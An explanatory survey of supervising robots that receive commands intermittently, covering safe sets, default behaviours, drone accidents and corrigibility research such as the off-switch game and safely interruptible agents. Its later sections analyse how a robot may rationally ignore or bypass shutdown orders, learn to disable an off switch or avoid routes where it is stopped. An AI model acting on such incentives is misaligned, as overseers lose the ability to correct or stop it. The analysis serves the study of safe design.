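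A capable group of robots can need little steering on a real mission. In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) describe their entry in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a search-and-rescue competition run by a US defence research agency. Robots had to find objects such as backpacks and phones in unfamiliar tunnels and caves and report each object's position to within 5 metres. Each team could have only one human supervisor during the run.

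The team used two wheeled robots and two four-legged ones. The robots chose their own routes, shared maps when they were in radio range and kept exploring when they weren't. When a link was available, the supervisor could send a robot to a particular place or drive it with a joystick. The supervisor did this five times in the 60-minute prize run, and the team finished third.

Four robots running for 60 minutes give at most 240 robot-minutes, or one intervention for every 48. If each intervention took a minute, the fan-out formula would put the number of robots one supervisor can handle at 49. That is far too high, because the supervisor also had to check the robots' reports, correct an object's type or position if needed, and submit the reports for scoring. That work grows with the number of robots, however well they drive. The supervisor could intervene so rarely partly because the robots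 had a useful default, which was to keep exploring, and in an empty tunnel this mainly put the robots themselves at risk.

### Longer plans or more frequent ones

A supervisor can also give fewer commands by making each one cover more of the route. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) shows how designers can compare such arrangements before they build a robot. Its graph links each function, such as path planning, to the information it uses, and each link can limit how old that information may be. If the information is too old, the simulation first runs the function that updates it. When an operator enters several waypoints ahead, the information stays usable for longer, so the robot can work alone for longer.

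The disadvantage is that a longer plan has more time to become outdated. Let each command cover $L$ metres, let the robot move at $v$ metres a second, and let new obstacles appear at a rate of $r$ per metre of route per second. The robot reaches a point $x$ metres along the route $x/v$ seconds after the command, so the expected number of new obstacles it meets is

$$\int_0^L \frac{rx}{v}\,dx = \frac{rL^2}{2v}$$

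If each obstacle requires one extra command, the number of commands per metre is $1/L + rL/(2v)$. This is lowest when $L=\sqrt{2v/r}$. For the inspection robot, with one new obstacle per metre per hour, the best plan length is 60 metres, or two minutes of driving. The supervisor then gives about 33 commands per kilometre, half of them planned and half in response to obstacles. With plans of 15 metres or 240 metres, the total is about 71. If obstacles are a hundred times rarer, the best length rises to 600 metres.

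This calculation counts all commands equally, but an unplanned command usually interrupts the supervisor's other work, and the robot may have to stand still until it arrives. If an unplanned command takes four times as much of the supervisor's time as a planned one, the best length falls from 60 metres to 30.

How the person and the robot divide the work also matters. IJtsma and Hargis apply their graph to a ground vehicle at a disaster site, where either the person or the robot can plan the path, locate obstacles and work out the vehicle's position. They estimate the need for coordination from the number of links between the two roles. It was highest when the person only planned the path and the robot did the other two jobs, because path planning depends heavily on up-to-date information from those jobs. This result is awkward for intermittent supervision, where the obvious arrangement is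 for the supervisor to send a route and leave the rest to the robot. However, the estimate comes from the structure of one graph, not from observing operators, and IJtsma and Hargis offer the method for exploring designs rather than proving that one works.

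## Keeping the agent safe between commands

Reducing the supervisor's workload is of little use if the agent has an accident before the next command. A command can prevent harm only if

$$H > W + L + R$$

Here $H$ is the time left for the agent to begin avoiding the harm, $W$ is the wait until the supervisor gives the next command, $L$ is the time the command takes to arrive, and $R$ is the time the agent takes to react. The agent must be able to protect itself wherever this condition may fail.

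Suppose the inspection robot is heading for an open floor hatch that its sensors can't detect. If command intervals are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 seconds, about one in twenty is longer than 90 seconds ($e^{-3} \approx 5\%$), and the robot travels 45 metres in 90 seconds. To stop in time in 19 cases out of 20, it needs 46.5 metres of clear floor plus braking distance, allowing two seconds for delivery and one for reaction. For 999 cases out of 1,000, the 46.5 metres rises to about 105. An eight-hour shift has about 960 intervals, so one per shift will probably still be too long. As with the shortcut, a command helps only if the supervisor has noticed the hazard.

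A sensor that detects the hatch from three metres away would solve the problem if the robot can stop within two. $W$ and $L$ then drop out of the condition, and a longer gap between commands no longer increases the danger from the hatch.

### Semi-autonomous systems

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) formally defines this kind of self-protection. A semi-autonomous system works on its own under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach its goals. A type I system, such as the Mars rover Curiosity, plans without considering possible human help. When Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode and waits for engineers on Earth to make a new plan. A type II system includes in its planning what people might do and how uncertain that is. For example, a type II vacuum cleaner could plan to text its owner and be carried to the next floor.

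A system is in a dead end if it can no longer reach its goal even with human help, and in a live state otherwise. A rover in safe mode stays live by keeping its battery charged and staying in contact with Earth. If its battery goes flat and it can't recharge, it is in a dead end.

Zilberstein then assumes that people eventually act instead of neglecting the system forever. Given a model of human actions that satisfies this assumption, a strong system is "a semi-autonomous system of type II that always maintains a safe state", and any other system is weak. Curiosity may be very safe in practice, but it can't be strong in this sense because its planner doesn't model the engineers.

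A state is "safe", or live, here if the goal can still be reached from it. A robot that runs over somebody's foot but can still read its gauges is in a live state, so the designer has to specify separately that injuries count as dead ends. Which states are live also depends on the model of human actions. A realistic model includes delays and mistakes, so a strong system may have to override a command that leads to a dead end. That power is dangerous if the agent also has an incentive to resist being stopped. The system may also need idle actions that give a person time to respond.

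Zilberstein proposes a planner that first keeps the system in live states and then minimises the cost of reaching the goal. Suppose the inspection robot is waiting for a command 30 metres from its charger, with 40 units of charge. Driving uses one unit per metre and standing uses 0.1 units per second. The robot can wait for 100 seconds and still get back, but about 3.6% of waits last longer. This planner therefore sends it to the charger after 100 seconds, even in the middle of a job. If somebody in the plant would bring a spare battery, running out of charge isn't a dead end, and the robot can stay where it is.

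Checking every reachable state for dead ends is fairly simple if there is time. But on large problems, the planner has to start acting on an incomplete plan. Zilberstein hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can often cover every state needed for safety, even if it doesn't yet show how to reach the goal.

Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, turn this into an extended MDP. The state records who is in control, $i$, as well as the situation, $s$. Each decision has an ordinary action, $a$, and names who should be in control next, $j$. The probability that the next situation is $s'$ and that $i'$ is then in control is

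$$T_+(s',i'\mid s,i,a,j)=\begin{cases}T_i(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } i=j=i'\\[2pt] T_i(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(i'\mid s,i,j) & \text{if } i\neq j\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$T_i$ describes what happens when $i$ acts, and $\rho$ gives the chance that an attempted transfer succeeds. A capability function $\psi(s)$ lists who can act in each state $s$, and a state is live if that list includes whoever is in control. In the paper's example, the driver can use every road, but the car can drive itself on only some of them. A policy is strong if it guarantees live states, and a system is strong if its optimal policy is strong.

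In Wray and colleagues' model, a car sends its driver increasingly insistent messages to take control as it nears a road it can't drive. The safety guarantee depends on the assumption that the car can always abandon the transfer of control safely by pulling over. If a driver takes 10 seconds on average to respond, with exponentially distributed times, and the last lay-by is 20 seconds ahead, the car will have to use the lay-by about 14% of the time. In a tunnel with no lay-by, the assumption is false. The model also can't represent a driver who grabs the wheel uninvited, because control can change hands only if the current decision includes a transfer.

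### Safe sets

A safe set contains the states from which an agent can avoid harm by its own actions, without a new command. If there are finitely many states, a computer can find it by elimination:

- It marks every state in which harm has occurred.
- It marks every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state.
- It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark.

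The unmarked states are the safe set. In each of them, at least one action is certain to lead to another unmarked state.

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, describe the version for continuous motion. The robot's state $x$ changes according to $\dot{x}=f(x,u,d)$, where $u$ is the robot's control and $d$ is a disturbance such as wind, both within known limits. A function $l(x)$ is negative inside obstacles and positive outside them. The calculation treats the motion as a game in which the control steers away from the obstacles while the disturbance pushes towards them. If $\xi^*$ is the path when both do their best, then

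$$V(x)=\min_{0\le\tau\le T} l(\xi^*(\tau)), \qquad \Omega=\{x : V(x)\ge 0\}$$

$V(x)$ measures how close the robot comes to an obstacle in the worst case over a time $T$, and $\Omega$ is the safe set. A "minimally invasive" controller lets the robot do anything inside $\Omega$ and takes over only at the boundary, where it applies the action that best avoids the obstacle. This suits an agent with a slow supervisor because the controller intervenes only when the agent is about to lose its last chance of avoiding harm.

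For the inspection robot driving towards a wall, the calculation is simple. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and braking of at least $b$, it needs a distance of

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second, with a reaction time of one second and braking of at least 0.125 metres per second squared, needs at most 1.5 metres to stop. This calculation is correct only if the model of the floor is right. If oil on the floor reduces the braking to 0.05 metres per second squared, the robot needs 3 metres. If it starts to react 1.5 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall at about 0.4 metres a second.

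Other moving things are harder to include in the disturbance. A person can walk three times as fast as this robot, so if the disturbance includes anything a person could do, no state in an open hall is safe. The modeller has to assume limits on what people will do, and the guarantee then covers only people who stay within those limits. It also covers only obstacles the robot has detected, and only for the time $T$. If $T$ is 90 seconds, the guarantee ends before the next command arrives in one interval out of twenty.

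### What looks safe to the supervisor

A supervisor may step in when a robot is in no danger, which wastes attention that other robots need. McPherson and colleagues suggest that people have their own safe sets, based on an imperfect idea of how the robot moves. A supervisor who thinks the robot turns slowly will intervene while it still has plenty of room to turn.

One method estimates the supervisor's safe set from the points where the supervisor intervenes. It starts with a library of value functions $V$, each for a different maximum turning rate. If the supervisor always means to intervene at the same value of $V$, but with some random error, the most likely function is the one whose values vary least across the intervention points. The robot then begins avoiding an obstacle when it reaches the boundary of the estimated safe set, instead of waiting until the physical limit.

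Twelve people took part in the experiment, and the results cover 11 of them. Each participant first drove a simulated robot for a minute, then watched robots approach obstacles and chose when to intervene. Finally, each supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. The robots had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle, and the participant had to remove any that a robot had missed. Removing an obstacle lost half as many points as a crash. An intervention counted as unnecessary if every robot nearby had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

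| Safe set used by the robots | Unnecessary interventions per trial | Share of the standard set's total: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (true dynamics) | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned from the participant | 7.31 | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Conservative (obstacles treated as twice their size) | 4.68 | 29% | 37.3% |

Both alternatives were significantly better than the standard set, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On this measure, doubling the size of the obstacles worked at least as well as learning from each person. The learned set allowed shorter detours for 9 of the 11 participants, but the participants showed no clear preference for it, and trust didn't rise significantly.

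Participants watched the screen throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a supervisor is away. But the idea is useful for a supervisor who only glances at a robot now and then. If the robot always stays inside the supervisor's own safe set when it has detected an obstacle, then a robot outside that set has not detected the obstacle, and the supervisor should intervene at once. The learned set must never extend beyond the physical one. The experiment excluded anyone whose set did, but a working robot would need to use whichever limit is stricter.

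### Accepting human input within hard limits

People also make dangerous mistakes while giving commands. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas) describes a way to let an operator steer a robot at any time without making it break its safety rules. The operator gives the robot three kinds of task in temporal logic. The robot always satisfies hard tasks, such as avoiding obstacles and returning regularly to the charger, and satisfies soft tasks, such as patrolling every base, as far as it can. The operator adds temporary tasks, which have deadlines, during the run.

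The planner first finds every state from which the robot could no longer satisfy the hard tasks. This includes places from which it couldn't get back to the charger, as well as obstacles. The robot's velocity is then

$$u = u_r + \kappa(d)\,u_h$$

where $u_r$ is the robot's own steering, $u_h$ is the operator's, and $d$ is the distance to the nearest forbidden region. The weight $\kappa$ is 0 up to a safety distance and rises smoothly to 1 over a buffer beyond it. If the safety distance and the buffer are both one metre, the operator's steering has full weight from two metres, half weight at 1.5 metres and 6% at 1.25 metres.

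The operator provably cannot push the robot into a forbidden region, because at the region's edge the operator's input has zero weight and the robot's own steering points away. This holds only if the map is correct and the robot can change velocity instantly, though Guo and colleagues expect the scheme to extend to other kinds of motion.

The same formula makes stopping difficult. To hold the robot still, the operator has to steer exactly against its motion, but when the robot is 1.25 metres from a forbidden region, steering this way cancels only 6% of its speed. The operator therefore can't stop the robot by steering if somebody who isn't on the map is standing in its way. The robot needs a separate stop command that $\kappa$ doesn't weaken.

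A temporary task might be to pick up a sample at one place and deliver it to another within five minutes. The planner tries inserting the pickup and the delivery at every possible point in its current plan. It picks the combination that adds the least cost while meeting the deadline and not breaking a hard task. If no combination meets these conditions, it picks the one with the lowest sum of delay and extra cost. The robot will therefore still deliver the sample late, even after the laboratory has closed, unless the operator cancels the task.

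### Choosing a default behaviour

Staying in a safe set still leaves a choice of what to do when no valid command is in force. The five common defaults fail in different ways:

| Default | Where it works well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground robot on an empty, level floor | The agent needs power to stay safe, or is blocking traffic |
| Hold position | A hovering aircraft, or an arm supporting a load | Fuel or charge runs out before a command comes |
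| Continue | Exploring an empty tunnel | The old command is stale |
| Return | An agent with a clear way back | Something has blocked the route, or the return depends on equipment that has failed |
| Finish the reversible part | A job with one final step that cannot be undone | The agent misjudges what it can undo |

The last option is useful when a command may have lapsed partway through a job. If the supervisor ordered the inspection robot an hour ago to drain a tank, the robot can drive to the tank and read the gauge, but leave the valve shut until somebody confirms the order.

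Stopping by default can cause an accident. A hovering aircraft, for example, needs its engine running to hold position. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes the loss of a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, in November 2000. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, so its instruments showed a height of two feet while it hovered at 500. When the crew commanded it to land, it descended two feet, and the software registered a landing and shut down the engine. The helicopter fell from 498 feet.

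For an agent on the ground, the right default can depend on its location. Suppose the inspection robot is halfway across a six-metre forklift lane when its command lapses. Forklifts come at random, one every two minutes on average. If the robot drives on, it clears the lane in six seconds, with a 5% chance that a forklift comes first. If it stops until the next command, which takes an average of 30 seconds to arrive, and then drives on, the chance is 24%, so it should finish crossing before it stops.

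A stop order can also go to the wrong machine. According to Williams, a US Army crew sent an "engine kill" command to a Shadow, a small reconnaissance aircraft, after a failed automatic landing. The aircraft never received the command because the antenna had been damaged, and the command stayed queued in the ground station's software. When the crew used the same station to take control of a second Shadow on its approach, that aircraft received the old command and crashed. A stop order should identify the machine it is for, and the software should not send it to any other.

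Even regaining contact carries risks. In 2004, an Altair, another uncrewed aircraft, went into its lost-link mode while the crew moved control from a failed console to the one beside it. As the second console came online, the engine shut down, apparently because a fuel switch on that console was in the wrong position. The pilot restarted the engine.

Returning to base can fail too, if the default for a broken control station still depends on someone at the station doing the right thing in time. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2022) concerns a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, that crashed in North Dakota in August 2021. After a workstation locked up, the aircraft headed home on a stored route, but it didn't descend as planned because the pilot had failed to disconnect the ground communications link before the aircraft reached the start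 of its approach.

### Robots that move without an instruction

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (October 2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues found that a robot controlled by an AI model can move when it has no instruction, though a designer may assume it will hold still. They tested six saved versions (checkpoints) of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tests used a simulated kitchen with 200 starting arrangements and ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove.

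Given an empty instruction, none of the six checkpoints held still in any trial, even though an arm counted as still if it moved less than five centimetres, touched nothing and completed no task. Five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of trials. The sixth, SmolVLA, did so in only 2.5%, but it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 trials.

The training method explains much of this. The models learn from demonstrations that begin with an instruction and end when the task is done, and some developers also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. As a result, the training data contains no examples of waiting.

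Jang and colleagues then tried other instructions on the two GR00T checkpoints. The robot did a different task in the same kitchen, when told to, in 92% of trials with one checkpoint and 96% with the other. When the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", the robot never held still, and it completed some other task in 61% and 73% of trials. For these two models, the instruction affected which task the robot did but not whether it started.

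The simplest remedy, putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, never kept a robot still. Three checkpoints completed more unrequested tasks with this prefix than without it, and SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1%.

The second remedy was a gate that compares the model's first planned movements under the given instruction with those under an empty one. If the two are nearly the same, the robot holds still for the whole trial. The table gives the range of results for an empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx":

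| Checkpoint | Completed an unrequested task (empty instruction, no gate) | Held still with the gate | Success on real instructions, without / with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned for the study | 63.0% | 98.5–100% | 92.5% / 91.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 43.5% | 99–100% | 96.0% / 97.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 66–100% | 96.0% / 73.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 100% | 75.5% / 67.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 96–100% | 95.5% / 95.5% |
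| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 100% | 92.0% / 87.5% |

The gate worked well for most models but not for π0.5, so a designer would have to test it on each one.

The third remedy was further training in which 15% of the instructions were empty or meaningless, and the models were taught to hold still in response to those. Three models trained this way never completed a task when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", but their arms often drifted. Across these inputs and six new neutral sentences, one model held still in 87.5% to 100% of trials, depending on the input, and another in only 1% to 57%. None of the three held still when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of those trials.

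A designer can also block the robot's movements whenever there is no command. That deals with an empty instruction, but "do something" and "xxx" still get through, and the check happens only once, before what may be minutes of action. Other software can also replace an empty instruction, as one widely used package does by sending GR00T "Perform the task." So when a command expires, deleting it is not enough. Separate software has to stop passing on the model's movements and start the default behaviour, which may be something other than freezing if the arm is holding a full glass.

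These tests used one simulated kitchen and no dangerous tasks, so they measure unrequested action rather than harm. They are still strong evidence against assuming that such a model will wait by default.

### A taxi command and a stored plan

A valid command can be dangerous too if it triggers a stored plan that nobody has checked. On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk returned early to Edwards Air Force Base in California because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay. According to *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the test programme, air traffic forced the aircraft to use a secondary contingency plan. It landed normally, but nobody had validated the plan's taxi instructions. When the aircraft began to taxi, it accelerated, left the runway and ended up with its nose in the sand.

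*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) says that the operator commanded 6 knots and the aircraft accelerated to 155 knots, or about 290 kilometres an hour. Williams explains that the planning software inserted a speed of 155 knots between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a set amount. The programmers meant this for descents and didn't expect two points on the ground to differ so much in altitude. The crew didn't know that the plan contained this speed when they told the aircraft to taxi.

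Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, says the aircraft landed at an alternate airport, while the RAND history, Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* and Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, place the accident at Edwards. The RAND history describes the faulty instruction as an acceleration and right turn suited to the period after take-off, and neither it nor Williams mentions the 6 knots. Williams is probably the better source on the software error, because he reports receiving the complete accident board report, while the RAND history cites excerpts in a trade newsletter.

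Planning a single mission took weeks or months, and the team was often preparing five or more at once. The accident report listed this workload among the contributing factors. Contingency plans are easy to neglect under such pressure because most of them never run, but when they are needed, something has already gone wrong and the crew has the least time to check them.

Watching the aircraft would have been a weak safeguard, because at 155 knots it covers about 400 metres in five seconds. If the system had shown the crew the stored speed before they confirmed the taxi command, they could have caught the error. A fixed speed limit on the ground that no mission plan could override would have prevented the acceleration even if the crew had missed the error.

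## Whether the agent has reason to accept the next command

A stop command protects people only if the agent does not interfere with the means of stopping it. An agent that plans ahead accounts for the commands it expects, so whether it accepts or resists correction depends on how correction would affect its expected reward.

Suppose the inspection robot is about to take an action worth $U$, and the supervisor may cancel it, which leaves 0. The chance of cancellation changes the robot's expected value by

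$$-P(\text{cancel})\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{cancel}]$$

In the earlier valve example, closing the valve gains 10 with probability 80% and loses 30 otherwise, so it is worth 2 on average. If the supervisor cancels exactly the mistakes, the robot gains $0.2 \times 30 = 6$ on average and has reason to accept supervision. If the supervisor cancels one closure in five at random, the robot loses $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ on average and would do better without supervision. A robot whose planning method leaves out cancellations has no reason to seek or avoid supervision in either case.

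### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies the favourable case, in which a robot and a person both want to maximise the person's utility $U$, but only the person knows $U$. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch; announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has utility 0.

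Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A rational person allows the action whenever $U$ is at least 0, and the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\} \ge 0$$

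The first term is what waiting gains over switching off, and the second is what it gains over acting at once. For the valve they are 8 and 6, so $\Delta$ is 6. The incentive is never negative, because the person's decision is free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The robot has reason to accept the next command only if the person's choice is related to $U$. If the robot models the person's stops as random, as in an ordinary MDP, waiting is never better than the best alternative.

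The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that closing the valve is right, $\Delta$ falls from 6 to 0.3. In the game the person answers immediately, but a real supervisor takes time. If each second of waiting lowers the payoff by 0.1, the robot that is 80% sure gains by asking if the average answer takes less than a minute, while the robot that is 99% sure gains only if it takes less than three seconds. A confident robot with a slow supervisor therefore has little reason to ask, even though they have the same goal.

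The game also has no outcome for silence, so a designer has to add one. Let $r$ be the chance that anybody answers, and assume that waiting does no harm. If the robot leaves the valve open when no answer comes, asking is worth $8r$, which is better than acting at once only if $r$ is above 25%. If it closes the valve when no answer comes, asking is worth $2+6r$, which is never worse than acting at once. Leaving the valve open is the more cautious default, but it gives the robot less reason to ask a supervisor who may not answer.

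Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a further limit of their game, which assumes that the robot learns about $U$ only from the person's decision. If the robot could learn about $U$ in other ways, it might prefer to stay in control until it had done so. The inspection robot makes about 30 observations between commands, so the assumption is usually false for a robot like this.

### When deferring stops paying

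Sometimes the person is a less reliable judge than the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the valve supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8-14e$, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 43%. For the robot that is 99% sure, the limit is about 3%.

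They derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ is normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the supervisor is discerning, and less reason when the supervisor overrules it often. A robot that is certain of $U$ waits only if the person is perfectly rational. Designers can't solve this by making the robot very unsure of everything, because it then does less useful work. Long absences probably make the condition harder to meet, since a supervisor who has just returned knows less about the situation and is more likely to be wrong.

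The robot may also have information that the person lacks. Suppose its sensor shows that closing the valve is right, but the supervisor can't see the reading and would refuse. Asking is then worth 0 and acting is worth 10. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the two have different information, even an agent helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play. More communication never lowers their expected payoff, but a limited channel can make the agent defer less. The supervisor can't tell a robot acting on a good private reading from one acting on a broken sensor. Long intervals between commands increase the difference in information, because the robot keeps observing while the supervisor doesn't.

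A more basic failure is a mistake in the robot's reward model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) adds a shutdown order and a possible programming error to the supervision POMDP. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a robot learns what a person wants.) The robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky path at 2 or 54 instead. Both values are above 1, so no order from the person can change its choice. The faulty robot therefore loses 50 in 5% of all runs. Even if every other run earned 2, the average would be −0.6.

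Adding an ordinary shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the order, the person can ask for the safe path and shut the robot down if it takes the other one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can bypass the point where the order takes effect will do so, and the average becomes negative again. Rewarding shutdown doesn't help either, because a large reward makes a working robot shut down too, and a reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned leaves it nearly indifferent, so a trivial advantage on either side determines whether it shuts down.

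These are constructed examples, so they show that the incentive can fail but not how often it will. They still support Carey's conclusion that a stop should rely on a small, verified piece of software rather than on the whole reward model being right.

Carey's supervisor gives an order at every step. Suppose instead that commands arrive at random, 30 seconds apart on average, and that the faulty robot spends 10 seconds in the place where the shutdown order works. A command then arrives in time in 29% of cases, and the average result drops from 0.9 to about −0.8. The robot would have to spend 29 seconds there for the average result to reach zero.

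### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns from experience may learn from being interrupted. If the supervisor keeps stopping it at one doorway, it may learn to avoid the doorway, or whatever it associates with the supervisor.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, look for learning methods without this side effect. They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, for example by "drive to the dock", rather than as an event in the robot's surroundings. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the agent should end up with the policy that would be best if people never interrupted it again, however often they have done so before.

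Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property, and that a related method, Sarsa, needs only a small change to have it. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, regardless of which action the robot took next. Sarsa instead uses the value of the action the robot took next, which may have been the interruption.

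As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the result requires limits on how often interruptions occur. A robot that never finishes an action can't learn what the action is worth. Suppose the supervisor interrupts the robot's $n$th attempt to pass the doorway with probability $1-1/\sqrt{n}$. Although interruptions become more likely with each attempt, the robot completes about 199 of its first 10,000 attempts, and the number keeps growing. If the probability is $1-1/n^2$, the robot completes fewer than two attempts on average, however long it tries.

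The result requires that interruptions not be too frequent, so it easily holds with a slow supervisor. It has a different drawback for planning, because a robot that expects no further interruptions is too wary of the shortcut and too quick to close the valve. The robot also does not learn why it was corrected. If a supervisor has stopped it at an open hatch a hundred times and then goes home, it will drive towards the hatch again unless its own reward penalizes the fall.

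*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that changes an agent's chosen action before it takes effect. Its modified-action MDP adds to the ordinary MDP a rule that maps the chosen action to the executed one. Langlois and Everitt find that, in the long run, some common reinforcement learning algorithms ignore the modifications completely, while others avoid, to varying degrees, those that lower their reward.

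The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) traces the difference to how each algorithm treats modifications to the agent's actions. Q-learning assumes that nobody will modify the next action, as does Sarsa when it uses the action the agent chose. When Sarsa instead uses the executed action, it ignores a modification of the present action but accounts for later ones, and it learns to disable an off switch.

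Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 1 by reaching a gauge, either by a 20-step route on which the supervisor stops half its trips or by a 40-step route without stops. With a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning gives the short route a value of 0.818, so the robot keeps using it. For the same task, a learning method that counts the stops gives the short route half that value, 0.409, so the robot prefers the long route, which has a value of 0.669.

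A supervisor who rarely intervenes also gives the second robot less reason to change its route, because it switches only if more than 18% of trips end in a stop. Learning takes longer too. Langlois and Everitt describe the end point of training, so a developer can't use their results to predict how a robot will behave after ten interruptions.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati let the agent decide at every step whether to involve the person. An existing policy, which they leave unchanged, proposes an action. The agent then chooses "play" or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses "trust" or "oversee".

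| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| Agent asks | Proposed action | Person's decision: the proposed action, another action or shutdown |

A human override has no effect when the agent acts without asking. Overman and Bayati deliberately designed it this way to represent settings in which forcing an intervention is impossible or too expensive and safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. Their guarantees therefore concern when an agent has reason to ask. A machine that can hurt somebody also needs a stop that works whatever the agent and the human choose.

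The first theorem needs two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that each player's value splits into a shared part $\Phi$ and a part that the player's own policy can't change:

$$V^{\text{agent}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{agent}},\pi_{\text{person}}) + G(\pi_{\text{person}}), \qquad V^{\text{person}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{agent}},\pi_{\text{person}}) + K(\pi_{\text{agent}})$$

The second condition is that $K$, the person's separate part, doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking. Under both conditions, if switching from "ask" to "play" in one state doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the person's either. This is because $G$ stays the same when the agent switches, so if the agent's value doesn't fall, $\Phi$ doesn't fall, and $K$ doesn't fall by assumption.

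The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward. Their values are then equal and the theorem is obvious, so most of the work is writing a reward that accurately describes what the person wants. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the person's value by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. For $\kappa = 0.01$, this bound is 4 at a discount factor of 0.99 per second, but 500 at the 0.99992 needed to plan an hour ahead.

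The second theorem assumes a shared reward with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. It also assumes that at least one pair of policies never carries out an unsafe action, where "unsafe" means whatever the designer has listed as unsafe. In the safe pair with the lowest expected oversight penalty, neither player can lower that penalty by changing policy alone while keeping the pair safe. A third result limits the loss on the original task to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if each correction loses at most $\varepsilon$. Shutting down usually doesn't meet that condition.

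#### The two experiments

Overman and Bayati first trained a policy to cross a 10×12 grid, then put lava in three places on its usual route. When the agent asked and the person oversaw, the system took a random action that avoided the lava, so the person needed to recognise danger but did not need to know the way. The share of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of learning. The agent's and the person's rates of intervention each fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

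The other experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user hadn't said which guests. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of agent and "human" separately. On 30 tasks held back from training, the results over ten runs were:

| Situation | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |
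| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The two models learned to coordinate well without exchanging messages. But no people took part, and the simulation made a step safe whenever the agent asked for oversight and the other model provided it. The experiment therefore tests whether the models learn when to ask and when to oversee, but not whether a person would make the right correction.

#### With an absent supervisor

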